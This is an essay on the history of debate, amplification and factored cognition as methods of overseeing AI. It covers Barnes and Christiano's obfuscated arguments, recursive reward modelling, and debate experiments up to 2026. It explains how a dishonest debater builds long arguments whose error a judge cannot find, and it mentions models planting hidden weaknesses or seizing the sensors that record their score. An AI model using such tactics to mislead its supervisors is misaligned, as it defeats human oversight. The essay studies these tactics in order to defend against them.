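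Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but Alice can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and any step she checks is almost certain to be right. Suppose she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, and she checks steps at random without making mistakes. After finding 100 correct steps, she should still think there is a 47% chance of an error. She would have to check about 950 steps to bring this down to 5%. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need an elaborate debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

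Real judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and each debate ends on one randomly chosen step, sound arguments lose 1% of the time and flawed ones lose about 1.1% of the time. Training would need an enormous number of judgements to learn from such a small difference.

### How to build such an argument

Alice doesn't need to know where the error is, or even that her claim is false. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, she picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

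A, and A ⇒ F.

If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. (Logicians count an implication with a false premise as true, so the two are never wrong together.) Bob can tell which to attack only if he knows whether A is true. Alice then defends each of her assertions, X, by picking another such statement, B, and asserting

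B ⇒ X, and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X.

If X is true, both of these are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Each round doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds, one of 1,024 assertions is false.

Alice looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were correct and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process on the new claims. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough useful falsehoods for her answer to follow easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked on every physics question they were studying.

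They also give an example from cryptography in which the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is not prime. A quick test can show this without finding its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. To know which claim to dispute, Bob would have to know roughly where the factors lie. If he always knew this, he could factor the number, which is believed to be extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work in a debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime.

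Barnes and Christiano found no such giveaway in the physics arguments, because honest arguments were long and fragile too. They drew two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides might disagree only about whether a statement was 96% or 100% certain, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the right answer for the honest debater to win. One reader suggested that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of this deceptive kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but a physicist may be suspicious because she has solved many problems and senses that an approach will get messy, which she can't prove to a layperson.

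The problem does not arise for arguments that are short enough to check in full or robust enough to test with random checks. A robust argument remains correct unless many of its steps are wrong. If an argument of 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are false, then checking 30 steps at random will find a false step in a failed argument about 96% of the time.

### Why the theorem survives

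Obfuscated arguments do not contradict the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would know whether each of the 1,000 steps is true and could identify the error. The extension to NEXP relies on the same assumption.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a trained model with limited computing power could represent enormous arguments compactly and unpack whichever part the judge needed to see. The physics debates gave them a reason to doubt this. An expert often reaches an answer through concepts that she trusts because they have worked before. An argument that a layperson can check must do without those concepts, so it may be much longer and have a different structure. The expert's knowledge may then not help her find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can be justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write,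 in a reasonable time, a supporting argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are problems for which someone can write out a complete proof of reasonable length that a checker can verify quickly, and the checker may choose at random what to examine. A reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance and quote from the other's. The reply was that this works, and is close to how Barnes and Christiano imagined running debate in practice, but still limits the judge to conclusions in MA. Debate would still be useful for arguments too long for a judge to read alone, but its original appeal was that a short debate could settle a question whose full argument nobody could write out.

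Irving and others had raised the possibility of such arguments in theory years earlier. The new finding in 2020 was that people arguing in ordinary language could often produce them on purpose. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol to deal with the problem. They take the physics debates as a sign that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings.

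Barnes and Christiano thought amplification had the same weakness, even though no liar chooses its sub-questions. In reply to a reader, they explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose a person splits a question into plausible parts, and the model's answer to one part deep in the tree is a confident guess. The final answer may be wrong even though everything the person sees looks fine. She can't tell this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it, and the model is trained so that she doesn't have to. They gave only this outline and planned a longer post, and another reader later asked where it was.

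It is unclear how often this would happen by accident. Training in debate rewards Alice for finding a confusing breakdown, whereas in amplification such a breakdown would have to come from a person's unlucky choice of sub-questions or from a model that had learned to give answers people accept.

### Where the blame went

Barnes and Christiano blamed the assumption of unlimited debaters, and especially their own hope that trained models would behave as if they were unlimited. They now called that hope "overly optimistic". They also openly narrowed the honest-equilibrium claim. They had expected the honest debater to win on any question with an argument, of any length, whose individual steps a person can follow. Now they expected this only when the argument is short enough or robust enough, and they wrote that many important decisions have no such argument. The failure was also the kind of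 negative result that the researchers had said would count against the project.

They still found it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has some long argument that people could follow one step at a time, and they identified this in a footnote as the factored cognition hypothesis. Obfuscated arguments can't refute the claim that such step-by-step arguments exist. They show only that debaters may fail to find a false step, which leaves open whether true answers have checkable arguments. Still, a claim about "a substantial proportion" of what a model knows is more modest than one about every question that matters.

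Some evidence supported assigning the blame this way. The debaters knew the correct answers and could begin to write honest arguments for them, while errors repeatedly proved hard to find. But the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano published were unfinished, and they admitted that in one of them the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on a certain node. Someone less committed to decomposition could have concluded from the same debates that even a puzzle in a popular physics book may have no breakdown that a layperson can judge with reasonable effort. That would count against the efficiency version of the hypothesis. Barnes and Christiano came close to conceding this when they wrote that any argument debate can verify may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They presented this as a limitation of debate and amplification, and did not revise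 the hypothesis.

### Debate without decomposition

Demski published *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* on 29 December 2020, six days after Barnes and Christiano described the problem. The post replaces decomposition with the assumption that every bad argument has a defeater. Demski adapted this assumption from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would be terrible by someone's own values, there is always a way to explain why to that person.

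His two-point penalty for being refuted is meant to make debaters concede when they are beaten. If the penalty were one point, a debater could gain a point by making a false objection and at worst lose it again. False objections would then gain points on average, because the debate might end before the opponent replied. With a two-point penalty, an objection is worth making only if the opponent has less than a 50% chance of convincingly answering it.

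This is a problem when lies are easy to invent. Suppose Alice lies and Bob has a true objection, but he expects her to answer it with another convincing lie 60% of the time. He would score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 points on average by objecting, so he does better to concede, and the first lie stands. Shah's main objection is the more general one that honesty has no advantage if convincing lies never run out. Demski accepted that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule. But he preferred the weaker assumption that convincing lies, even if they never run out, are harder to find during training than honest replies.

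Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for Demski's assumption about bad arguments, because Bob can lose even if the assumption is true. The false step among Alice's 1,000 has a defeater, since anyone who found the step could explain what was wrong with it. But Bob has to search through all 1,000 steps to answer the argument, which Alice can build by repeating one simple move.

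## 2021 to 2023: what the authors gave up and what they kept

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years, and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability that would help align more capable systems. Commenting on a post about the announcement on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai asked why interest in debate and amplification outside OpenAI seemed to have fallen so far in three years. He suspected the cause was obfuscated arguments, which honest debaters know to be wrong but cannot refute. Leike and Christiano both replied, and the blogger Zvi reprinted much of the exchange under the writers' names in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

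### What Leike and Christiano said in 2023

Leike wrote that he didn't really understand why so many people had changed their minds. He thought there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification or his own related method would scale indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for some time on the tasks he cared about most, chiefly alignment research.

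Christiano thought debate or amplification probably wouldn't scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was now working on, and he called obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign yet that these arguments were a practical problem for aligning systems modestly more capable than people. He also doubted Dai's explanation for the loss of interest. Research on decomposition and debate had mostly dealt with "more boring practical issues", and he didn't think obfuscated arguments much influenced what most people chose to study.

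| Question | Before 2021 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How far do the methods reach? | Barnes and colleagues looked for debate rules that work however hard the question | Christiano: unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress |
| Is HCH aligned? | Christiano hoped in 2016 that a version someone could build would be | Christiano: Leike's safety argument doesn't depend on it |
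| Can people divide up hard thinking? | Christiano saw a good chance in 2018, and expected good demonstrations within a year or two if so | Christiano: decomposition is a core part of the default approach at all the laboratories |

Christiano openly narrowed his claim about how far the methods could scale, naming the limit and the main reason for it. He and Barnes had already conceded much of this in 2020. Leike's "never" is harder to classify. He co-wrote neither 2018 paper, and in December 2022 he had written that his own method would not scale indefinitely, so he may have been reporting a view he had held for some time. But other people had hoped for one that would, and had given reasons. If nobody should have held that hope, its failure does not count against the programme, which is a convenient conclusion for someone about to rely on the same family of methods.

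### A question about HCH

Christiano also told Dai that Leike's case for safety was quite different from the case for amplification. It relied on claims about offence and defence between teams of weak agents and strong agents, rather than on the "goodness of HCH".

A questioner, apparently Dai again, then asked for the latest thinking on whether HCH is good. He had searched for positive arguments and found few. He asked why anyone should trust a tree of people when human reasoning is so unreliable, citing Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. Most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking both boxes, which Dai counts as an error. In a tree made of copies of one such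 theorist, every copy would make the same choice, so a vote among them would not correct it. Dai invited Christiano to guess how a future historian might explain why HCH had nevertheless been a good target for AI. Nobody appears to have answered him.

HCH had begun as Christiano's best specification of a person's enlightened judgement, and now he was recommending his colleague Leike's plan partly because it could do without HCH. This looks like he was abandoning the claim that HCH is aligned. At least where Leike's plan is concerned, he wasn't quietly shielding the claim from criticism, because the plan doesn't use it. He did not say whether he had come to doubt the claim or had only stopped needing it, though people often leave forum comments unanswered, and he had already said he was looking for new ideas. The difference matters to anyone still working on amplification, since by his own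 account the argument for that method depends on HCH.

### Evaluation is easier than generation

In Leike's method, recursive reward modelling, people judge a model's work, and the developers train the model on those judgements. When the work becomes too hard for people to judge alone, the developers train other models to help them, for example by pointing out bugs in a program. People have to judge the helpers' work too, with further helpers if necessary. In amplification as first proposed, the person and her helpers have to produce the answer that the new model learns to imitate, whereas in recursive reward modelling they only have to judge an answer, which the model can find by any method.

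The method therefore needs a premise that amplification does not. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, states it as "evaluation is easier than generation". If this is true, people with AI assistance have an advantage over a similarly capable model whose work they are checking, and they keep it as tasks get harder because their AI assistants improve along with the model. Leike wanted a first system good enough to speed up alignment research, so he did not need the advantage to last forever. Once that system existed, people could spend their time judging its proposals instead of writing their own.

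He offered examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Football fans can see which team is winning even though they could never play at that level. Buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either.

Leike's example was NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging one. When the organisers gave the same papers to two committees, the two reached the same decision on 77% of them. Leike found this impressive for so little reviewing effort. Zvi thought the figure was terrible, because one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so at least 11.5% of the decisions were mistaken. He also objected to comparing the hours, because most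 of the work on a paper is routine. Painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but hardly any of the 20 hours goes into choosing the colour.

If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them (both accepting 6.25% and both rejecting 56.25%). The reviewers' 77% agreement rate is therefore only 14.5 percentage points better than chance.

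Leike accepted that there are exceptions to the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. It is easier to write one's signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise one that somebody else has encrypted. When he used the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that the reverse is true of digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can verify. Leike agreed, and said he would claim that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He made the same claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* says he may be right but notes that evaluating alignment research is difficult at present.

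### When the work is meant to deceive

Nobody in the football and phone examples is trying to fool the judge, a problem Leike himself raised. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will see only ordinary code. If she is afraid to run the code, she may find it easier to write her own version than to find the flaw.

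A critic in a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that any process that rewards research for looking promising to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is sound, and that reviewers accept every sound proposal and reject 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals they accept ten sound ones and about 50 flawed ones, so five in six of the proposals they accept are wrong. That is before any training. A model that developers then train to win acceptance will produce more of whichever kind it finds easier to write. (The figures are invented, but the result will be similar wherever good proposals are rare.)

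In the 2023 thread, Leike took Christiano's remark about offence and defence to be about whether a capable agent could slip something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human supervisor who has an equally capable AI system trained to help her. Like the honest-equilibrium claim, this concerns the outcome of a contest, but Leike could tolerate many losses in which sound work is rejected because the model can't give evidence for it. For example, if a model's code relies on an intuition that a number is prime and the model can't support it, the supervisor's assistant points this out and she discards the code, even though the intuition may be sound.

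Obfuscated arguments then make supervision less efficient, because the supervisor rejects whatever she can't check, including some truths as well as some lies. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar limit in 2020, when they concluded that a judge can rely only on arguments that someone could write out and check. Leike thought the lost efficiency would matter less in alignment research than in a product that has to compete in a market. But rejecting what can't be checked only helps if the assistant notices that the evidence is missing. An argument of 1,000 plausible steps seems to offer plenty of evidence, and Leike did not explain how the supervisor would recognise that it was obfuscated.

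### What remains of factored cognition

Leike distinguished his method, recursive reward modelling, from factored cognition, a term he used for amplification through imitation. He observed that amplification hardly relies on his premise about evaluation, but he did not discuss whether recursive reward modelling relies on the factored cognition hypothesis.

Assisted evaluation must depend to some extent on dividing up the judging. If a model has written a research paper, one helper might check the proofs, another the code and a third the statistics. A person then reads their three reports and decides whether the paper is any good. This divides the evaluation, and no helper has been asked to look for a flaw in how the proofs bear on the experiment. Leike wanted people to be able to trace every judgement back to the ground truth by evaluating each assistance task separately and then evaluating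 the larger task with that assistance. This is possible only if judging hard work can be split into parts that people can do. Ought had made a similar switch in 2019, from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of an expert's work.

Leike openly dropped the requirement that people divide up the work of producing an answer, but he kept it for judging answers. He said less about what would show that evaluation can't be divided, so there is some reason to call his keeping the requirement there quiet shielding. In his defence, he described the recursion plainly and proposed measuring whether a model detects flaws that it doesn't report. He also wrote that if conference reviewers agreed no more often than chance, it would count against automating alignment research. When Yudkowsky asked how the new team would know it was failing, Leike listed progress on each part of the research, how well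 the alignment of GPT-5 went, and how fast the technology was developing, none of which specifically tests decomposition.

Christiano disagreed with Leike about how much a supervisor should have to understand. She can judge a proposed action before the system carries it out, or judge the result afterward. If she judges proposals, she will reject good actions whose benefits only the system can foresee, and her system may fall behind its competitors. If she judges results, the surest way for the system to score well may be to seize the sensors or computers that record its score. Christiano preferred judging proposals, which he called process-based supervision. He thought Leike gave results a larger role, but he wasn't sure. In practice, he expected people to use a mixture and adjust it as evidence came in.

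Whether a supervisor judges work on paper or by its results affects how much of the factored cognition hypothesis a developer needs. A supervisor who judges a bridge design on paper has to follow the engineer's reasoning, so somebody must set it out in steps she can assess. If she can wait to see whether the bridge stands up, she doesn't need the reasoning.

### Ought and Christiano change direction

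Ought stopped running its experiments on people and built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. In 2022 it argued that developers should supervise the process by which a model reaches an answer as well as the outcome. Ought kept the aim Stuhlmüller had stated in 2018, that a bad result should be possible only through steps people had endorsed, and the assumption that useful work can be done in such steps. It no longer tried to show that people with 15 minutes each could match an expert who has months, though it was less clear that it had narrowed its claims. On a charitable reading, it had moved the hypothesis to tasks researchers need done, where a bad decomposition produces a bad tool and users complain. A critic could answer that people already knew how to divide the work of searching the literature and extracting findings. A good assistant for those tasks is weak evidence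 about the textbook exercise that had worried Stuhlmüller, and a bad one could always be blamed on the model.

Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, which in 2021 published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check. Leike summarises one of its cases. A model predicts biological processes in great detail and designs a drug, but can't explain why the drug works. Even with equally capable assistants, people can't tell whether the drug is safe without trying it on patients, and a trial would miss side effects that take years to appear. The research kept the problem that amplification was meant to solve, and it still considered how amplification and debate might help. It gave up the hope that a model's knowledge always comes with an argument that people could follow step by step. Barnes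 and Christiano had claimed this in 2020 only for a substantial proportion of what a model knows, and Christiano now turned to the remainder. He narrowed the hypothesis openly and took the negative result of 2020 seriously, but this meant that his own research no longer tested the part of the hypothesis that survived.

### Wentworth's case that problems rarely factor

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought there was already enough evidence to abandon the hypothesis. In 2022 he published what he called a rant, warning that it expressed his intuitions and was less kind than his considered opinion. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that bureaucracies work badly even though most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, because coordination and good ways of dividing work between people are scarce. He added that anyone who has worked for a while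 at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen people fail to factor problems.

Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contracts would write alone. He had seen the same problem between product designers and engineers. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve it, and they still have no general solution. He also pointed to Ought's relay, in which programmers handed unfinished problems to one another. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought anyone should have predicted this result.

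A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams described how the failure happens. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. If they are replaced with 100 people who each have a tenth of the time, the project collapses. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and nobody will think of it unless one person knows about both.

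Dai, though sceptical about HCH himself, replied that economists attribute most such inefficiencies to people's differing interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, as all the copies in HCH do, most of the costs of doing business together should disappear. Wentworth answered that people at the startups he had worked for, with about 20 employees, had wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought prices and similar devices mainly carry information that people need even when they share a goal. Another commenter supported him with an example from the pandemic, in which the members of a shared house trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

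Dai accepted the story but not the conclusion, because gathering information is expensive for a household, whereas HCH has unlimited free labour. He asked why shared goals and free labour would not be enough. Wentworth's best answer, which came from elsewhere in the discussion, was memetic selection, a problem Christiano had acknowledged years before. Persuasive messages spread up the tree whether or not they are right, and more free labour makes this worse because a larger tree produces more of them.

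Shah also pointed out that every worker in HCH is a copy of one model, so its designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, while a company has to train each employee. He added that the tree can be vastly larger than any organisation in history. Wentworth was not persuaded by the point about size, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He accepted the point about a shared way of cooperating, but said that if so much depended on it, it should be central to the proposals and people should be testing it on humans now.

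Shah could also show that he had expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he guessed that ten-minute turns would slow work on one of the harder problems by a factor of more than 50, and that the players might never solve it. Because he had predicted this in advance, the relay's results should not have lowered his confidence much. He thought half-hour turns would have given the players a much better chance. That version would have been a fairer test of his view, but he mentioned it only in 2022, after Ought had moved on.

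Wentworth's evidence mainly concerns what people can divide up for themselves with reasonable effort. It is a serious objection to amplification, because amplification needs the search version of the hypothesis. It counts for less against debate, because a bad contract doesn't show that no checkable argument exists. He also dismissed debate as an extremely long jury trial, but offered little beyond the comparison. His case became less decisive once Leike had narrowed the target to alignment research. Wentworth had argued that amplification needs the large majority of real problems to factor, whereas Leike needed only one field in which people could judge the work. However, people often disagree about what counts as progress in that field.

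Wentworth exempted Christiano from much of his criticism. He recalled asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what he would do when Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano answering, roughly, that he would go back to more foundational research. Three years later, Christiano had done so. If Wentworth remembered correctly, Christiano had decided in advance how failure would change his own work.

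Christiano abandoned a line of research but went on believing in decomposition. In the 2023 thread he said that it seemed, if anything, more likely than before to be an important ingredient in aligning AI systems. His main regret was that working on it with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had been premature. He thus blamed the tools rather than the hypothesis, as Lakatos's negative heuristic requires. The charge of quiet shielding is strongest where he gave no equivalent of the deadline he had offered in 2018. In his favour, he called the priority of such work a reasonable topic for controversy, and his claim was now much weaker. Decomposition can be an important ingredient even if many problems can't be decomposed, whereas his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky had depended on people being able to break up the hard ones.

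## 2021 to 2026: experiments with language models

Christiano and Leike managed the OpenAI team that tried decomposition with GPT-3 on whole novels, two years before Christiano called such work premature. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose summaries because people can write them, but they are very expensive to supervise because a rater has to read the novel first. They estimated that collecting training data from people who read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per example as their own method.

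### Summarising books in pieces

In that method, a program cuts the book into passages and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of summaries, repeating this until one summary covers the whole book. At every level, people compare two summaries against their source text and choose the one they prefer, and the developers train the model towards those choices.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on the 40 most popular books published in 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the readers' own summaries were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to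 the next.

Some errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The model reported a proposal of marriage, because only the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues had already given the model its summaries of earlier passages, which relaxes the idea that each task needs little context. They doubted that such measures could handle a book that builds up love or resentment through small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's judges had struggled similarly with film reviews whose tone was clear only from a whole paragraph.

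The team wrote that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting". Christiano and Leike thus co-wrote a paper that treated decomposition itself as a possible cause of a disappointing result, which people protecting a hard core would not do. The team also suggested changing the protective belt by letting the model learn how to split a book instead of following a fixed rule.

Because a program supplied the decomposition, the experiment could not have refuted the search version of the factored cognition hypothesis. It could have counted against the efficiency version, but the result was encouraging because people supervised work on books they had not read. The scattered hints are a possible counterexample to the existence version. A different decomposition might catch them, such as one that includes a question about signs of resentment for every passage, but somebody would first have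 to suspect that resentment matters.

Beyond capability, the experiment also bears on alignment, because it shows how Christiano's premise about teams can fail without any bad intentions. Raters judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so a rater who saw only the passage had no reason to reject the proposal of marriage. Models trained on just the opening part of the tree also did about as well on whole books as models trained on all of it. This is a good result for capability, but it means the model did the higher-level work without anyone having checked it at that level. Wu and colleagues noted that the tree helps oversight by letting a person trace an isolated claim in the final summary back to the original text, but nobody tested whether this would expose a model that was trying to mislead.

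### One long chain of reasoning

Language models have since become much better at mathematics and programming by writing out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats this as a kind of decomposition too, in which the model picks one answer out of many through a series of smaller choices. The possible sequences of choices form a tree.

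A model writing the five-hundredth step of a long chain can read the previous 499, so the chain is not factored cognition. The model resembles the solitary thinker in Harth's argument against HCH, who can use each answer to choose his next question. Success with long chains therefore supports the common view that thinking proceeds in steps, but provides no evidence on whether the steps could be divided among people who know little of the rest.

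Which approach works better depends on the task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several ways of splitting up work and reported that mathematics and reasoning suit a single chain or a plan carried out in order, while writing and comprehension suit a plan whose parts run in parallel, the arrangement closest to HCH. This fits Stuhlmüller's earlier worry about the textbook exercise. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* cites studies in which excessively long reasoning made models less accurate, but it also cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which did excellently on mathematics with chains that look convoluted to people.

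If a single chain solves mathematical problems more efficiently than a tree of small tasks, that counts against the efficiency version of the hypothesis in mathematics, but not against the existence version. A convoluted chain is still a poor substitute for the endorsed steps that Stuhlmüller wanted. A developer who replaces the tree with one long chain may get a more capable system but lose the reason for trusting its results.

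### Debates about a hidden text

Most early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. This is an easy way to ensure that the judge knows less than the debaters.

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate such questions for one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate (recounted in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). The same result from longer debates could have counted against the honest-equilibrium claim, at least as a guide to how human judges behave, but one or two turns leave little time to expose a lie.

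In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge decide how long to continue, but each extra round slightly lowered her score. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions one expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges saw the same amount of argument per round in both formats.

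Before hearing any arguments, judges nearly always gave each of the two answers close to a 50% chance. They chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Much of the rise from 50% occurred because judges could not read the story, so any honest quotation from it helped them. This does not explain the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, because consultants could quote the story too.

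When Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue in place of people, debate and consultancy did equally well. They suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either deceiving or arguing. On its own, this kind of excuse could protect any theory, but it implies that a difference between the two methods should appear once models argue better.

If the honest-equilibrium claim is right, more skilled debaters should also make judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants should make them less accurate, because a consultant who lies faces no opposition. If debate mainly rewards rhetoric, skill should make judges less accurate in both settings. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with GPT-4 and found both of the differences in accuracy that the programme predicts. Their analysis of the mistakes also fits these predictions. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the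 honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which should happen more often as consultants improve.

Later experiments with models on both sides supported the debate half of the prediction. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debaters chosen for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against copies of themselves and compared the judge's accuracy at different levels of debater skill. Julian Michael, who worked on that experiment,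 said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

The claim about consultancy is less certain. Michael explained that the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Because the consultant was wrong half of the time, such a judge would be right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time, so the comparison mostly measures the judge's gullibility. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge.

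This is still the best example of a result that the programme predicted and a rival view did not. The result could have contradicted the honest-equilibrium claim, but did not. However, the setup somewhat favoured the correct answer, because the judge knew that every marked quotation was genuine and a story usually contains more support for the right reading than for the wrong one. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debate about an image that a "blind" judge cannot see. The judge has to rely on descriptions instead of genuine quotations, and the paper warns that an eloquent model can lead it to the wrong answer by inventing a description.

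### When the judge can see everything

Supervisors of a very capable model may have all the documents they need and still not follow its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks in 2024. In six of them, including tasks in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had all the information the debaters had. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters, and equally strong or weaker models served as judges.

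Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. They also compared debate with asking the judge the question directly. Debate helped judges who could not see the article, but they did no better than judges who could read it. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none.

Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a judge who did significantly better than when answering alone, or even as well as a judge who could read the article, but they saw neither result. They also warned that debate can easily outperform a consultant who has to lie half of the time. When they let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

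They remained optimistic and gave two reasons. They had tested debate only as an aid to judging, not as a way to train models, and developers had trained the judges to answer questions rather than to assess arguments. Both reasons protect the honest-equilibrium claim, but each led to a further experiment, one of which used human judges.

Carro and colleagues ran an experiment on debate and consultancy with human judges in 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 participants were not experts, and those who judged alone each saw a single debate or consultancy. The researchers recorded the judges' prior beliefs and arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false general belief about the topic.

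| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People who saw a debate changed their minds in the right direction, while accuracy barely changed among those who met a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The percentages for individuals fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultant group and ended about nine points above it, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

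No text was hidden in this experiment, but Opus 4.5 knew many facts about the ten topics that its human judges didn't. The AI judges already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, and debate either helped them little or made them less accurate. The human result may therefore be another case of debate supplying missing facts, rather than evidence that it helps people follow reasoning beyond their own.

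*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to testing that. One model writes a program or solves a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid problems, and a critic says whether it agrees with the answer. The judge, which sees the whole problem, then decides whether the answer is correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the first model defends its own answer and there is no critic. The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones.

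| Debaters and judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Judge's gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
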